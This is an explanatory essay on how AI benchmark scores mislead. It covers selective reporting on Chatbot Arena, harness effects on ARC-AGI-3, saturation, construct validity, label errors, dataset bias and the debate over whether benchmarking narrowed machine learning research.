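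In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues report that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. As in the earlier example, picking the best of many results inflates the score, but here the chance variation comes from votes instead of questions. If chance typically moves a rating by 10 points, the best of 27 equally good variants will be rated about 20 points too high on average. Singh's team also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings 17 points apart, with four other models between them.

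Votes cast after the release are a fresh sample, so they correct for some of this luck, but not for a company building a version to please voters. Meta advertised a high rating for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later entered the leaderboard in 32nd place.

The companies whose models appeared most often on the Arena also received the most data from it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. To measure how much this data helps, they trained a small model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena conversations. On a related test that uses requests from the Arena, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% with no Arena conversations in the mixture to 49.9% with 70%, but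 its score on MMLU did not improve.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they had an interest in the outcome. Their count of private variants includes only models they could detect from outside. But the exact numbers do not affect their main complaint, which is that a reader who sees one rating cannot tell whether it is a company's only attempt or its best of 27.

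### Adapting the test setup

A benchmark score also depends on the software that connects the model to the test, often called a harness. The harness determines which tools the model can use and what it can remember between steps. Changing it can affect the score as much as changing the model. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the upgrade are not strictly comparable.

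The largest recent dispute concerned ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's game-playing test, on which models score higher if they need fewer actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders blamed much of this on the harness in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only a list of past moves and its brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of it.

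The two researchers kept the private reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. They had not designed these settings for the benchmark, since ChatGPT uses them too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

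ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The table's figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for two later models come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. But on the standard setup it scored lower than Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 81.2% according to Faisal. Comparing 100% with 81.2% would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order for the standard setup, the only one on which both have scores.

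Companies have an incentive to quote the higher score when a model's result depends on the software used to test it. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. But that headline gives the model too little credit, because OpenAI's best score on that standard setup rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra, and the harness cannot explain that gain.

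The adapted result is the better guide for someone who will use the model through OpenAI's products, where it keeps its reasoning. The adapted conditions are arguably also closer to those of the human players, who could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. The standard result is better for comparing companies, because no company chose the conditions. ARC Prize adds that a future general intelligence should be able to work within the standard setup, deciding for itself what to write down. That demand is reasonable, but it makes note-taking part of what the benchmark tests.

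### When the scores bunch together

Sooner or later, all this effort tends to bring a benchmark to saturation, the point at which leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks for language models, taken mostly from developers' reports and highly cited papers. For each one they compared the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

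margin = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

index = e^(−((s₁ − s₅)/margin)²)

The margin estimates how far apart two scores could be by chance on a test with n questions. The index is close to 1 if the five models' scores are within that margin and close to 0 if they are well outside it. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of at least 0.7 as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those reached at least 0.9.

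The figure of 29 depends heavily on the square root of n in the margin. The usual formula divides by n itself, but Akhtar and colleagues used the square root so that a few very large tests would not dominate. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test with 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. On their index, this test scores about 0.8, or highly saturated. With the usual formula it would score almost zero, because the two-point gap is more than four times the margin and very unlikely to be luck. When they tried the usual formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, though the order from most to least saturated remained similar.

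The index also does not depend on how high the scores are. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models stuck near 30% would count as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish from saturation. A new kind of model can raise stagnant scores, whereas scores near 100% have little room to rise.

Age and the number of questions predicted saturation most consistently, though the link with the number of questions is partly built into the formula for saturation, which includes that number. Age had a modest effect. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those older than five, a difference that could be due to chance. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually fit their models to a test that stays the same, but old tests would also become saturated if models were getting better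 at everything. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, and they warn against relying on private sets. This could easily mislead benchmark makers, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show that secrecy is useless. Also, secrecy is meant to stop models from memorising the answers, not from improving, and the study did not measure memorisation.

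A benchmark can be saturated with one setup and not with another. With the adapted setup for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six of its reasoning effort levels. With the standard setup, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so the same games were still useful for comparing the levels.

### Hardt's defence of rankings

Moritz Hardt has helped expose several of these problems but defends benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). Hardt argues that researchers can reasonably expect the ranking of models, but not their scores, to hold outside the test. If model A beats model B on ImageNet, it will probably beat B on new pictures too, even if both score 12 points lower. The ranking is enough for a field that mostly needs to know which of two methods to build on.

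ImageNet contestants all trained on the same pictures and had the same opportunity to fit their designs to the test, so any inflation affected their scores about equally. Competition may have limited the inflation, because researchers mostly build on methods that beat the previous record by a clear margin. They therefore take less information from the test set than if they reacted to every small change in score. Blum and Hardt's proposed leaderboard uses the same principle, announcing a new score only when it is clearly better than the last.

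The defence is weaker for language models, because the conditions are no longer equal. One company may have trained on thousands of imitation questions while another used none, or tested 27 variants while a rival tested one. Scores are then inflated by different amounts, which can change the ranking. Hardt's solution is to give all models the same training for a benchmark before testing them on it. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt did this with 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks. Rankings on different benchmarks had often contradicted each other, but they agreed much better after the training.

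This works only for models that outsiders can train, which excludes most of the leading ones. It also measures how good a model can become after training for a task, which is useful to a company choosing a model to fine-tune. A chat user, however, gets the model as it is and benefits from any such training its developer has already done.

For that person, much of what developers do to raise a score is progress on the task. The speech laboratories that tested their systems every hour were shaping them toward DARPA's test, and the systems got better at transcribing speech. Such a gain should also appear on new questions of the same sort, under conditions the developer did not choose. Construct validity is a separate matter: whether those questions represent what people want the model for.

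Both kinds of gain can raise a model's score on SWE-bench. Training on years of changes to Django may teach a model how the software fits together, which would help it fix bugs that nobody has found yet. Having memorized the name `edit_only` will help it with only one problem, which a programmer has already fixed.

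## When a dataset stands in for a real task

A high benchmark score shows only that a model does well on that dataset, even if no developer has tuned the model to the benchmark or leaked its answers. People usually want to know whether a program can recognise objects or fix software in general. Denton and colleagues compare benchmarks with model organisms such as the fruit fly. The comparison explains why researchers use stand-ins, but it fails in two ways.

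### Fruit flies and photographs

Thousands of laboratories study the same species of fruit fly, so each can build on the others' results. MNIST and ImageNet gave machine learning researchers the same advantage. But a fly differs from a human in many ways, so biologists have to check which results carry over to humans.

Biologists have good reason to expect many findings in flies to hold in people, because flies and people inherited many of the same genes from a common ancestor. ImageNet's photographs have no such link to hospital scans. A method that works on the photographs may still work on the scans, but researchers have to test it to find out.

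The comparison with laboratory flies also fails because people designed the dataset. Biologists breed standard strains of fly, but they did not decide how a wing develops, so they can learn from a fly that their theory of wings is wrong. ImageNet's makers chose its categories and decided which answers count as correct, so a model that identifies something the labellers missed is marked wrong.

Chess is more like a benchmark dataset than like the fruit fly, to which AI researchers once compared it, because people invented its rules. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes how the methods that most improved chess programs in the 1960s searched deep into possible sequences of moves. Searching further ahead makes a program better at chess but doesn't help it understand sentences.

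### From a score to a task

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they wanted to test traits such as personality that they could not observe directly. They introduced construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait it is said to measure.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this idea to benchmarks by splitting the inference from a score into steps. Suppose a program correctly labels 99% of the mushrooms in a test set as edible or poisonous, and a company wants to sell the program to people who pick wild mushrooms. The inference from the score to that use has four steps.

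| Step | Conclusion | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | It will get about 99% on new examples from the same source | The test examples are independent of the program, drawn at random and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It will do about as well on other mushroom datasets | Performance holds up with other examples and other ways of scoring |
| Conceptualization | It can tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones | The question, the examples and the scoring rule all match the real task |
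| Decision | People should rely on it | The benefits outweigh the harms, it is fair to different groups, and it has no bad side effects |

Statistics can largely settle the first step, and experiments on other datasets can test the second. The third also requires judgement about the task. The dataset may leave out species that grow where the customers live. Its scoring rule may also be unsuitable, since accuracy counts discarding an edible mushroom the same as eating a deadly one.

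Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher whom Raji and colleagues quote, made a similar point in 2012. An accuracy of 80% might be enough for a botanist sorting irises, but someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat would want at least 99%. Averaging a method's accuracy over several datasets therefore combines percentages that mean different things.

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

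### What ImageNet scores support

Freiesleben and Zezulka use these steps to ask whether better ImageNet scores meant progress in image classification. The evidence for extrapolation is good if only rankings matter, because models score many points lower on new pictures but mostly keep their order. Salaudeen and Hardt also took six algorithms that had improved results on ImageNet and trained them on a different dataset, ImageNot, where the gains were similar.

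ImageNet's scoring is harder to defend, because about 20% of its pictures have more than one plausible label and the dataset accepts only one. The contest allows five guesses, which helps but can produce odd results. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" count as correct, while "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" count as wrong, even if the picture shows a schnauzer sitting in a street. When experts listed every suitable label for each picture, the differences between models shrank.

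Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is a reasonable way to rank methods but a poor way to predict error rates elsewhere. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt found that even the rankings have limits when the images are specialised, such as retinal scans.

Low scores can mislead too. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams used survey data to predict how teenagers were doing at age 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for whether a household lacked necessities and 0.19 for school grades. These scores may partly reflect the limits of the survey rather than how unpredictable people's lives are. It covered only 4,242 families, with nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each, which is little data for learning which of those facts matter. Researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families. One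 child had done better at school than the models predicted because of strong support from people outside the household, which the survey had not recorded.

### Benchmarks of general ability

Raji and colleagues object most strongly to benchmarks that people treat as measures of a general ability, such as "language understanding". Their paper's title refers to a Sesame Street book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. The rooms follow no obvious plan, with one devoted to carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

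ImageNet and GLUE, a set of English language tasks, are two examples of datasets that stand in for a real task. GLUE's makers collected 30 proposals for tasks by informally asking colleagues, then chose fewer than ten, partly for practical reasons such as licensing. The tasks involve classifying single sentences or pairs of sentences. They do not systematically cover the skills needed to understand a language, and they mix knowledge of English with knowledge of the world.

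People have drawn broad conclusions from benchmark scores. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". SuperGLUE has eight tasks, including answering questions about a passage and working out which meaning of a word a sentence uses. None of them involves holding a conversation or writing an essay, so the score was no evidence that DeBERTa could do either.

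A limited test can measure a broad ability if its tasks are a fair sample, just as a pollster can learn about a whole country by questioning a thousand people, so the museum comparison goes too far. Raji and colleagues have a better argument in how GLUE's makers chose the tasks. They surveyed their own colleagues for suggestions, which does not produce a fair sample of language use.

Later evidence also suggests that many benchmarks measure something in common. When Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave models the same training before each of 24 tests, the models' rankings largely agreed across tests. This would be surprising if each test measured only its own peculiarities. But the tests could all leave out the same abilities, such as working with a confused customer for an hour.

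Freiesleben and Zezulka are more hopeful about measuring general abilities in language models, because users want to know how useful a model will be for many different jobs. They think such tests need a theory of the ability in question, including how it relates to other abilities and which tasks should reveal it. Researchers do not yet have such a theory of how language models work, and psychologists have found it hard to develop one even for people.

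### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often benchmark makers address these problems. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. For each benchmark, they recorded what the makers wanted to measure, which task they used, how they scored it and what they claimed.

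Of the articles, 78.2% defined the ability they were testing, but about half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different people. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query, while 28.5% used only artificial ones. Just 16.0% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

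The review also explains how borrowing questions can distort a test. Many benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's success on these problems does not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

The 53.4% figure describes what authors wrote about their benchmarks. It doesn't measure the benchmarks' quality, which can be high or low however much justification the authors gave. The reviewers also had to make difficult judgements. For the 46 articles that two reviewers read, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

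The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that developers now use to compare leading models. It also ends in 2024, and newer benchmarks may use realistic tasks more often. But even real tasks can be unrepresentative. The problems in SWE-bench Verified, for example, all come from 12 Python projects.

### Wrong labels

Some of the gap between a dataset and its task comes from wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm to pick out examples in ten popular test sets whose labels were probably wrong, and then had people check them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and the algorithm may have missed others.

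On a test with 3.3% wrong labels, a model that answered every question correctly would score 96.7%. A model could score higher only by repeating some of the labellers' mistakes. Scores near the top are therefore hard to interpret, because a model that scores half a point higher than another may just be better at predicting those mistakes.

But removing or correcting the wrong labels did not change the models' rankings. Label errors therefore matter more to someone who needs to know how often a product will fail than to a researcher choosing between two methods.

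### Soap, beds and washing machines

A dataset can have accurate labels and still represent some people's lives much better than others'. Raji and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis that traced 45% of ImageNet's pictures to the United States and about 1% each to China and India.

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries et al., 2019) tested six object recognition systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from around the world that also gives each household's income. All six did worse on items from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes under $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower for items from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States.

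Some objects, such as dish soap, look very different from country to country. Others appear in different places, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. DeVries and colleagues tested finished systems, so their results do not show which training data caused the gap, though it is unsurprising given ImageNet's mix of countries.

Later work shows that the labels make this gap harder to measure. Dollar Street groups objects by purpose, so a photograph of a straw mat can be labeled "bed" because someone sleeps on it. A program that answered "straw mat" would be marked wrong even though it had identified the object correctly. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) avoids this problem by giving each picture both the object's ordinary name and a description of its function, such as "object used for sleeping".

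Researchers who test ImageNet models on Dollar Street have to match the two datasets' categories. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) pairs "washing clothes/cleaning" with ImageNet's "washing machine", "drinking water" with "water bottle" and "everyday shoes" with "running shoe". If a family washes its clothes in a basin, a model that correctly identifies the basin gets no credit. Such mismatches probably affect poorer homes more, so they may account for part of the measured gap between richer and poorer homes, even if the model recognises the objects in both equally well.

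### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Hanna and colleagues open their essay with the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, and later write that her death shows benchmarks "can be misleading". They add that Uber had "most likely" tested the software on several internal benchmark datasets. The accident investigation supports a lesson about categories, but not the claim that a benchmark was to blame.

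The software sorted what it detected into vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and "other", and it used the label to predict where the object would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane, and it treated "other" objects as stationary. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only from their movement, and only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

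The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the crash, lists what the software made of Herzberg and her bicycle:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Alternating between the two |
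| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

By the last of these, the car could no longer steer around her. Uber had designed the software to delay emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm. After that second, the software planned only a gradual slowdown, because the braking it was allowed to use could not have prevented the collision.

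A test that only counted correct labels would have missed much of this. Calling Herzberg a vehicle throughout would get the same score as switching between "vehicle" and "other", although only the switching made the software disregard her earlier movement. The score could not show whether the car would avoid people, because that also depended on what the rest of the software did with each label.

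The NTSB's full report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone. The board also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, but it did not list a benchmark among the causes.

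Showing that a benchmark contributed would require evidence that the software had scored well on one, that the dataset contained too few people crossing the way Herzberg did, and that Uber had relied on the score when it put the car on the road. Hanna and colleagues provide no such evidence. Uber also had other ways of knowing about jaywalkers. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks. The NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

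After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep track of an object's earlier positions and to allow for jaywalking. It then ran a newer version on the sensor data from that night. According to Uber, this version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but the test had only one example, and Uber knew the right answer in advance.

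## Whether benchmarking narrowed the field

Benchmarks may also have affected which methods researchers work on. Critics say they turned AI into a monoculture, a field that concentrates on one approach at the expense of others. A farmer who plants a single crop can get a large harvest but has little to fall back on if the crop fails.

The argument starts from the fact that most benchmarks score only accuracy. Large neural networks gain more accuracy from extra data and computing power than other methods do. Researchers who want good scores therefore move to neural networks, and the other methods lose papers, students and funding. The field then loses whatever those methods did better, such as explaining their answers or learning from few examples, along with any discoveries they might have led to. Counting papers can help test whether the other methods lost support, but it can't show what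 the field missed as a result, because that research was never done.

### Counting papers on rival methods

Koch and Peterson give the fullest version of this argument. They conducted interviews and searched 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI venues for keywords related to five approaches. They then estimated how often new papers on each approach appeared and when that rate changed. The rate for deep learning began to rise sharply in 2013, the year after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly level.

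Koch and Peterson write that the other approaches "effectively faded away", which is true of these approaches' share of a growing field but not of the number of papers about them. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers a year on neural networks and 100 on a rival method. If the neural network papers rise to 900 a year and the rival's stay at 100, the rival's share falls from half to a tenth, although as many people as before may be working on it. Koch and Peterson also note that millions of data scientists still use the older methods where a large neural network would be impractical.

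The timing counts against a simple version of the claim that benchmarking narrowed the field. Benchmarks spread through AI after the DARPA speech contests of the late 1980s, but researchers worked on a wide range of methods for the next 25 years. Decision trees, which sort examples through a series of questions, were popular first. Support vector machines, which separate two categories by the widest possible gap, replaced them as the leading method in the mid-1990s, and models based on probability theory became popular in the 2000s.

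Koch and Peterson explain that these methods were about equally accurate on the small datasets and slow computers of the time, so researchers could choose between them for other reasons. Reviewers also looked at more than the final score. Many papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples. These learning curves favoured methods that could learn from little data, but tables of final scores have largely replaced them.

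Benchmarks were only one cause of the monoculture in machine learning. Koch and Peterson identify two others. Large datasets and graphics processors helped neural networks much more than rival methods, and technology companies began to spend more on AI than governments did. In 2022 the American government spent over $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. A company can be fairly sure that a larger model will score better, whereas a search for a new method may produce nothing. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was the "path of least resistance".

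*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes benchmarking and deep learning as a "symbiosis". Neural networks did well on benchmarks, and because their workings were hard to understand, reviewers had little except scores to judge them by. In a 2017 award speech, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because researchers could not explain why it worked. Yann LeCun replied that rejecting a successful method for lack of a theory was like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. His answer is a good one for someone who wants an accurate program but less satisfying for someone who wants to know when the program will fail.

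Koch and Peterson exaggerate the narrowness in places. They write that there were "essentially no major innovations" in the design of neural networks between 2017 and 2021. But in 2020 researchers used an existing network, designed for medical images, as the core of an important new method of generating images, in which the network learns to turn random noise into a picture.

### Why ImageNet mattered more than earlier contests

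Between May 2011 and September 2012, Jürgen Schmidhuber's team won four computer vision competitions with neural networks, but these wins affected the field far less than AlexNet's 2012 win on ImageNet. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) attribute much of the difference to ImageNet's size. Researchers took AlexNet's win as a sign that more data and computing power could bring progress on many problems.

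Dotan and Milli argue that the field changed its standard of success as well as its favourite method. Suppose method A is more accurate when trained on 1,000 pictures, and method B when trained on a million. B will win a contest that supplies a million. If researchers treat such contests as the measure of progress, they have already decided that performance with 1,000 pictures matters less. Supporters of A would have chosen a different contest, so the result cannot settle their dispute with supporters of B.

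The choice of standard has social consequences, because large companies can most easily afford the data and processors. Collecting the data may invade people's privacy, and training uses a lot of electricity. Dotan and Milli cite an estimate that training one especially large language model emitted over three times as much carbon as a car does in its lifetime. They also compare graphics processors to golden rice, a crop genetically modified to supply vitamin A. Even if the rice is cheap, people who rely on it depend on its suppliers, unlike people who eat vitamin-rich local crops.

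Dotan and Milli are right that a score based only on accuracy leaves out these costs. Their contrast between methods for large and small datasets is less sharp now that fine-tuning lets neural networks do well on many small datasets too. But this strengthens the point about power, because anyone who fine-tunes a network depends on whoever trained it first.

### Always the present state of the art

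Benchmarks may also affect what researchers expect progress to look like. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025), a short commentary, offers two hypotheses about this. The first is that benchmarks reduce conflict among AI researchers, who have long held incompatible theories. A ranking lets them agree on which program did better without agreeing on why. Campolo calls this "normalizing research". Working this way can also be enjoyable. The linguist Mark Liberman compared the speech researchers' cycle of adjusting and retesting to gambling, and called it addictive.

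Campolo's second hypothesis is that benchmarks encourage people to expect more of the same. When models approach the top score on one benchmark, researchers make a harder one. Each new record improves on the last without being a step toward an agreed goal. Eighteenth-century writers often used the longer phrase "the present state of the art", and Campolo thinks the field is still preoccupied with the present.

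This could explain how a field narrows without anyone deciding to narrow it. But model builders also use benchmarks to talk about the distant future. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examined the benchmarks these builders highlight and found that many are presented as signs of progress toward artificial general intelligence, although most test science and engineering subjects, especially mathematics. Campolo acknowledges that such hopes exist alongside the routine of small improvements. A new benchmark can also test something quite different from the old one. The games in ARC-AGI-3, for instance, have little in common with labelling photographs.

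### Ideas that had to wait

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) try to show what a field could lose by narrowing. Their paper, *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They borrow from biology the concept of exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one function later takes on another. For instance, bones that were part of the jaw in early mammals became part of the middle ear.

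An idea can turn out to be useful for something its inventors never had in mind, but only if it survives until then. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks make this less likely, because researchers have little reason to keep working on an idea while its scores are poor. They call this loss an "exaptation tax".

Critics who argue that benchmarking narrowed the field use neural networks as one of their main examples. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, support vector machines seemed to do better on the benchmarks of the time, and most researchers moved to them. A few groups kept working on neural networks, which became far more successful once there were larger datasets and faster processors. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a neural network with a kind of memory for sequences such as speech. It attracted few citations for about a decade but was later used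 in voice assistants.

Benchmark scores were only part of the reason researchers neglected neural networks. Koch and Peterson report that support vector machines also appealed to researchers because they came with mathematical guarantees, while neural networks were slow and hard to train. A neural network led LeCun's 1999 MNIST leaderboard. Researchers' liking for elegant theory may have hurt neural networks as much as benchmarks did.

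Machine translation is an example of how a benchmark can protect an established method. Researchers published an early neural approach in 1997, but statistical translation, which relied on probabilities estimated from existing translations, dominated until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the established method had years of tuning and software behind it. Anyone with a new method had to redo much of this work before the two could be compared fairly.

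However, Lotfi and colleagues also say that neural translation won only after computers, data and training methods had improved. If it could not have worked well before then, the benchmarks measured it accurately and did not delay it. Someone could test this by training a neural translation system with only the data and computing power of 2005 and comparing it with the statistical systems of that year. The paper does not report such a test.

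Lotfi and colleagues also give translation as an example of healthy variety. Translation researchers developed attention, which lets a network focus on the most relevant parts of its input. Others built on attention to create the transformer, the design behind current language models, and then AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Lotfi and colleagues credit a community of language researchers that kept its own standards. But according to Koch and Peterson, language research was one of the first parts of AI to adopt benchmarks, so one of the paper's best examples of an idea that proved useful elsewhere came from a heavily benchmarked community. Freiesleben and Zezulka count the protein work, which won a Nobel Prize in 2024, as the first benchmark-driven research to win one.

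The reception of generative adversarial networks also counts partly against the argument. In these pairs of networks, one produces images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. The 2014 paper that introduced them did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

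All these ideas eventually succeeded, which is a problem for an argument about lost ideas. Lotfi and colleagues concede that they cannot name an idea that the tax destroyed. They compare themselves to conservationists, who cannot say which lost species would have proved essential but still have good reason to protect many.

The comparison between neglected research and extinct species is only partly convincing, because a neglected paper stays in the library and people can have the same idea again. The mathematics behind backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks, appeared in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970. Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks in a 1974 doctoral thesis, and it became popular in 1986. The usual result of neglect may therefore be delay, although reviving a research group is harder than finding an old paper.

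Lotfi and colleagues are more persuasive about the future. People can usually agree on whether a photograph contains a bird, but they disagree about what would make an AI system safe or aligned with human values, and some definitions of fairness contradict each other. If everyone competes on the first available safety score, they may raise it without getting closer to what they want. This is a good reason to check safety benchmarks before relying on them, regardless of what happened to neural networks in the 1990s.

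Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, another paper from the same conference, complains that reviewers treat large models and elaborate experiments as signs of depth. This puts small groups with a simple idea at a disadvantage. Diaz-Rodriguez wants researchers to say what an idea predicts about a model's behaviour and then test the prediction, using a small model where possible. But the paper's examples are well-known published studies, so the field has evidently left some room for such work.

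### The case for competition

Benchmarks also have strong defenders. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician David Donoho (2023) attributes the speed of recent AI research to "frictionless reproducibility", a combination of shared data, shared code and competitive challenges. He thinks all three are necessary. A researcher can download another team's work, rerun the experiment within minutes, change something and see whether the score improves. Others can then build on the improvement just as quickly.

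| Missing part | What researchers lack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | A common dataset | Clinical research on private records |
| Shared code | Rivals' programs to build on | The Netflix contest |
| A challenge | A defined task and score | Exploratory data analysis |

Donoho does not think deep learning was essential. Over several decades, contests had already brought earlier methods to human-level performance on tasks such as recognising faces and fingerprints. Donoho expects that some other method would have improved similarly if companies had invested as much in it. Donoho adds that other designs could have matched AlexNet's gain in 2012, and that they are easier to explain and need far less computation.

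Donoho makes this point in praise of the contests, but it also helps their critics. If a more explainable method could have won in 2012 and nobody entered it, then chance played a large part in sending the field toward neural networks. It's unclear how much weight to give this argument, because researchers identified the alternative designs in hindsight.

Moritz Hardt accepts much of the criticism, including the complaint that benchmarks favour large technology companies. But in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers reused public test sets against statisticians' advice and the field advanced anyway. He argues that anyone who thinks AI has made real progress must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked.

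Hardt's main evidence is that ImageNet rankings mostly hold on other datasets. But these comparisons are mostly between neural networks, so they show little about rival methods. They also don't measure whether a model is easy to explain or needs little compute to run.

Benchmarks may even have helped neural networks overcome prejudice. *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023) collects several researchers' answers to questions about the field. One of them, Andrew Gordon Wilson, recalled "a lot of stigma around deep learning". He thought that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, researchers might have taken many more years to accept it, or might still not accept it.

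If Wilson is right, a benchmark helped an unfashionable method overcome its critics, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the monoculture argument. Researchers could dismiss a theory they disliked more easily than a lead of ten percentage points on a test they had all accepted. Schmidhuber's four earlier wins show that a good score was not always enough, but ImageNet was larger and more demanding than earlier contests. Each account may be true of a different period. A contest can help an outsider win and then make it harder for the next outsider, who has to compete with a method that thousands of people have spent years improving.

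The researcher Zachary Lipton thought the influence of any single benchmark was already declining by 2023. Researchers used to build hundreds of models for one benchmark, whereas developers now test each new model on hundreds of benchmarks, which gives them a broader picture of what it can do. This broader testing does less to diversify methods, since nearly all of these models are large neural networks.

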